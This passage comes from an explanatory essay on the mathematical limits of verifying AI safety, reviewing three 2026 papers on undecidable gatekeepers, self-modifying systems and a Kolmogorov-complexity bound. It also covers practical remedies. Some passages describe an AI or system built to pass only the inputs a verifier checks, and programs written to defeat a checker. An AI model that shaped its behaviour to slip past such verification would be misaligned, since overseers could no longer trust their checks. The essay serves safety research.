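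The fallback also depends on assumptions. If a monitor detects that the road is icier than the model allows, emergency braking may no longer be safe, because its safety proof assumed the grip in the model. The monitor has to detect the ice early enough for the car to slow gently, or the engineer has to prove the fallback safe under weaker assumptions than those used for the main system.

### Can a gatekeeper recognise every safe program?

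Three papers from 2026 argue that the verification of AI has mathematical limits. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. Suppose the rule is that a program must never make a particular payment, and that the gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every program that obeys the rule and reject every program that breaks it.

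The proof uses a program that runs a computation and makes the forbidden payment if the computation finishes, so the program obeys the rule only if the computation never finishes. A perfect gatekeeper could therefore identify every computation that never finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Violations are easier to confirm because anyone can run the program and wait for the payment, but a program that has not paid after a million steps might still pay on the next one.

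Two other rules require that a program's published output not depend on a secret and that the program eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle shows that, for each rule, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed.

The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation, that they have no limit on time or memory, and that the rule being checked is about their visible behaviour. With a time limit, a checker can always find the answer by running the program until the limit. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because the AI could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

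The theorem leaves room for a gatekeeper that rejects some harmless programs. Let O be the programs it must approve, P the programs that obey the rule and A the programs it does approve. It needs only

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

which resembles Gopinath's two limits on a system's behaviour. Linux does this for small programs that extend its core: it accepts those that its verifier can prove safe and rejects the rest. A gatekeeper can also require each program to arrive with its own proof. Or it can let the program run and block the forbidden payment when the program attempts it, as the refund guard does, without predicting anything about the program.

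Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent of which broke the payment-type rule. Running each program for 128 steps caught every known violation. But when Pérez-Acle wrote a program to defeat each checker, every checker that used less than the full time limit gave the wrong answer. Good results on random cases give little protection against an attacker, as with the agent that fails on one odd phrase.

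### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that can run any program and rewrite themselves without restriction. The argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953). No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita then proves that, for some ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next rewrite will preserve safety.

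Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that engineers could avoid such results by using only programs that are certain to stop. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search might take impossibly long. No algorithm can do the same for a property across all possible finite systems, but an engineer who wants to deploy one system needs an answer only for that system.

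A system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate, contrary to the paper's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have one. For example, an engineer can prove that a system stays safe if it switches for ever between two versions that have both been proved safe. The theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but it still allows proofs about particular systems. Gumbau Mezquita also allows for restricting which changes a system may make, or pausing it after each change until a verifier has checked the new version.

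Another of the paper's theorems is that any verifier that examines finitely many inputs can miss unsafe behaviour. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs the verifier will examine and badly on all others. The construction requires knowing those inputs in advance. If an engineer fixes the system first and then draws test inputs at random from those it will receive in use, the system can't have been designed to pass those particular tests. Such tests still give only statistical evidence of safety.

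### A limit based on complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the information in a piece of data by its Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A short program can print a million zeros, so they have low complexity, but a million random digits usually have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

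Let x record an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound system of proof, there is a size n beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \;\text{ and }\; K(x) > n.$$

Suppose it could. A program could search through all possible proofs, find the first one of this form and print its x. If the search program takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, writing n into the program adds only about 15 bits. The program would then print x using roughly 10,015 bits, contradicting the proof that no program shorter than 20,000 bits can do so.

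A rule can be simple enough for one small program to certify every compliant case, however complex the case is. If a customer sends a million random characters and the agent refunds £10 on a £20 order, the record is extremely complex, but a guard can confirm that it complies by comparing the refund with the order total. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity therefore does not follow. The limit that Gregory Chaitin established in 1974 applies to proving that a case is complex, and a verifier only has to prove that it complies. Hasan's recommendation that each output come with its own proof is still sensible, though the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary.

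None of the three results depends on whether the AI system is deterministic. Pérez-Acle and Gumbau Mezquita prove their theorems about deterministic programs, so making an AI system deterministic doesn't avoid these limits. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper judges each finished program, so it makes no difference if an AI writes the programs at random. Letting the gatekeeper make random choices doesn't help either, because if a randomized gatekeeper were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, a deterministic one could calculate the randomized gatekeeper's most likely verdict and always be right. Hasan's theorem concerns a single recorded output, however the system produced it.
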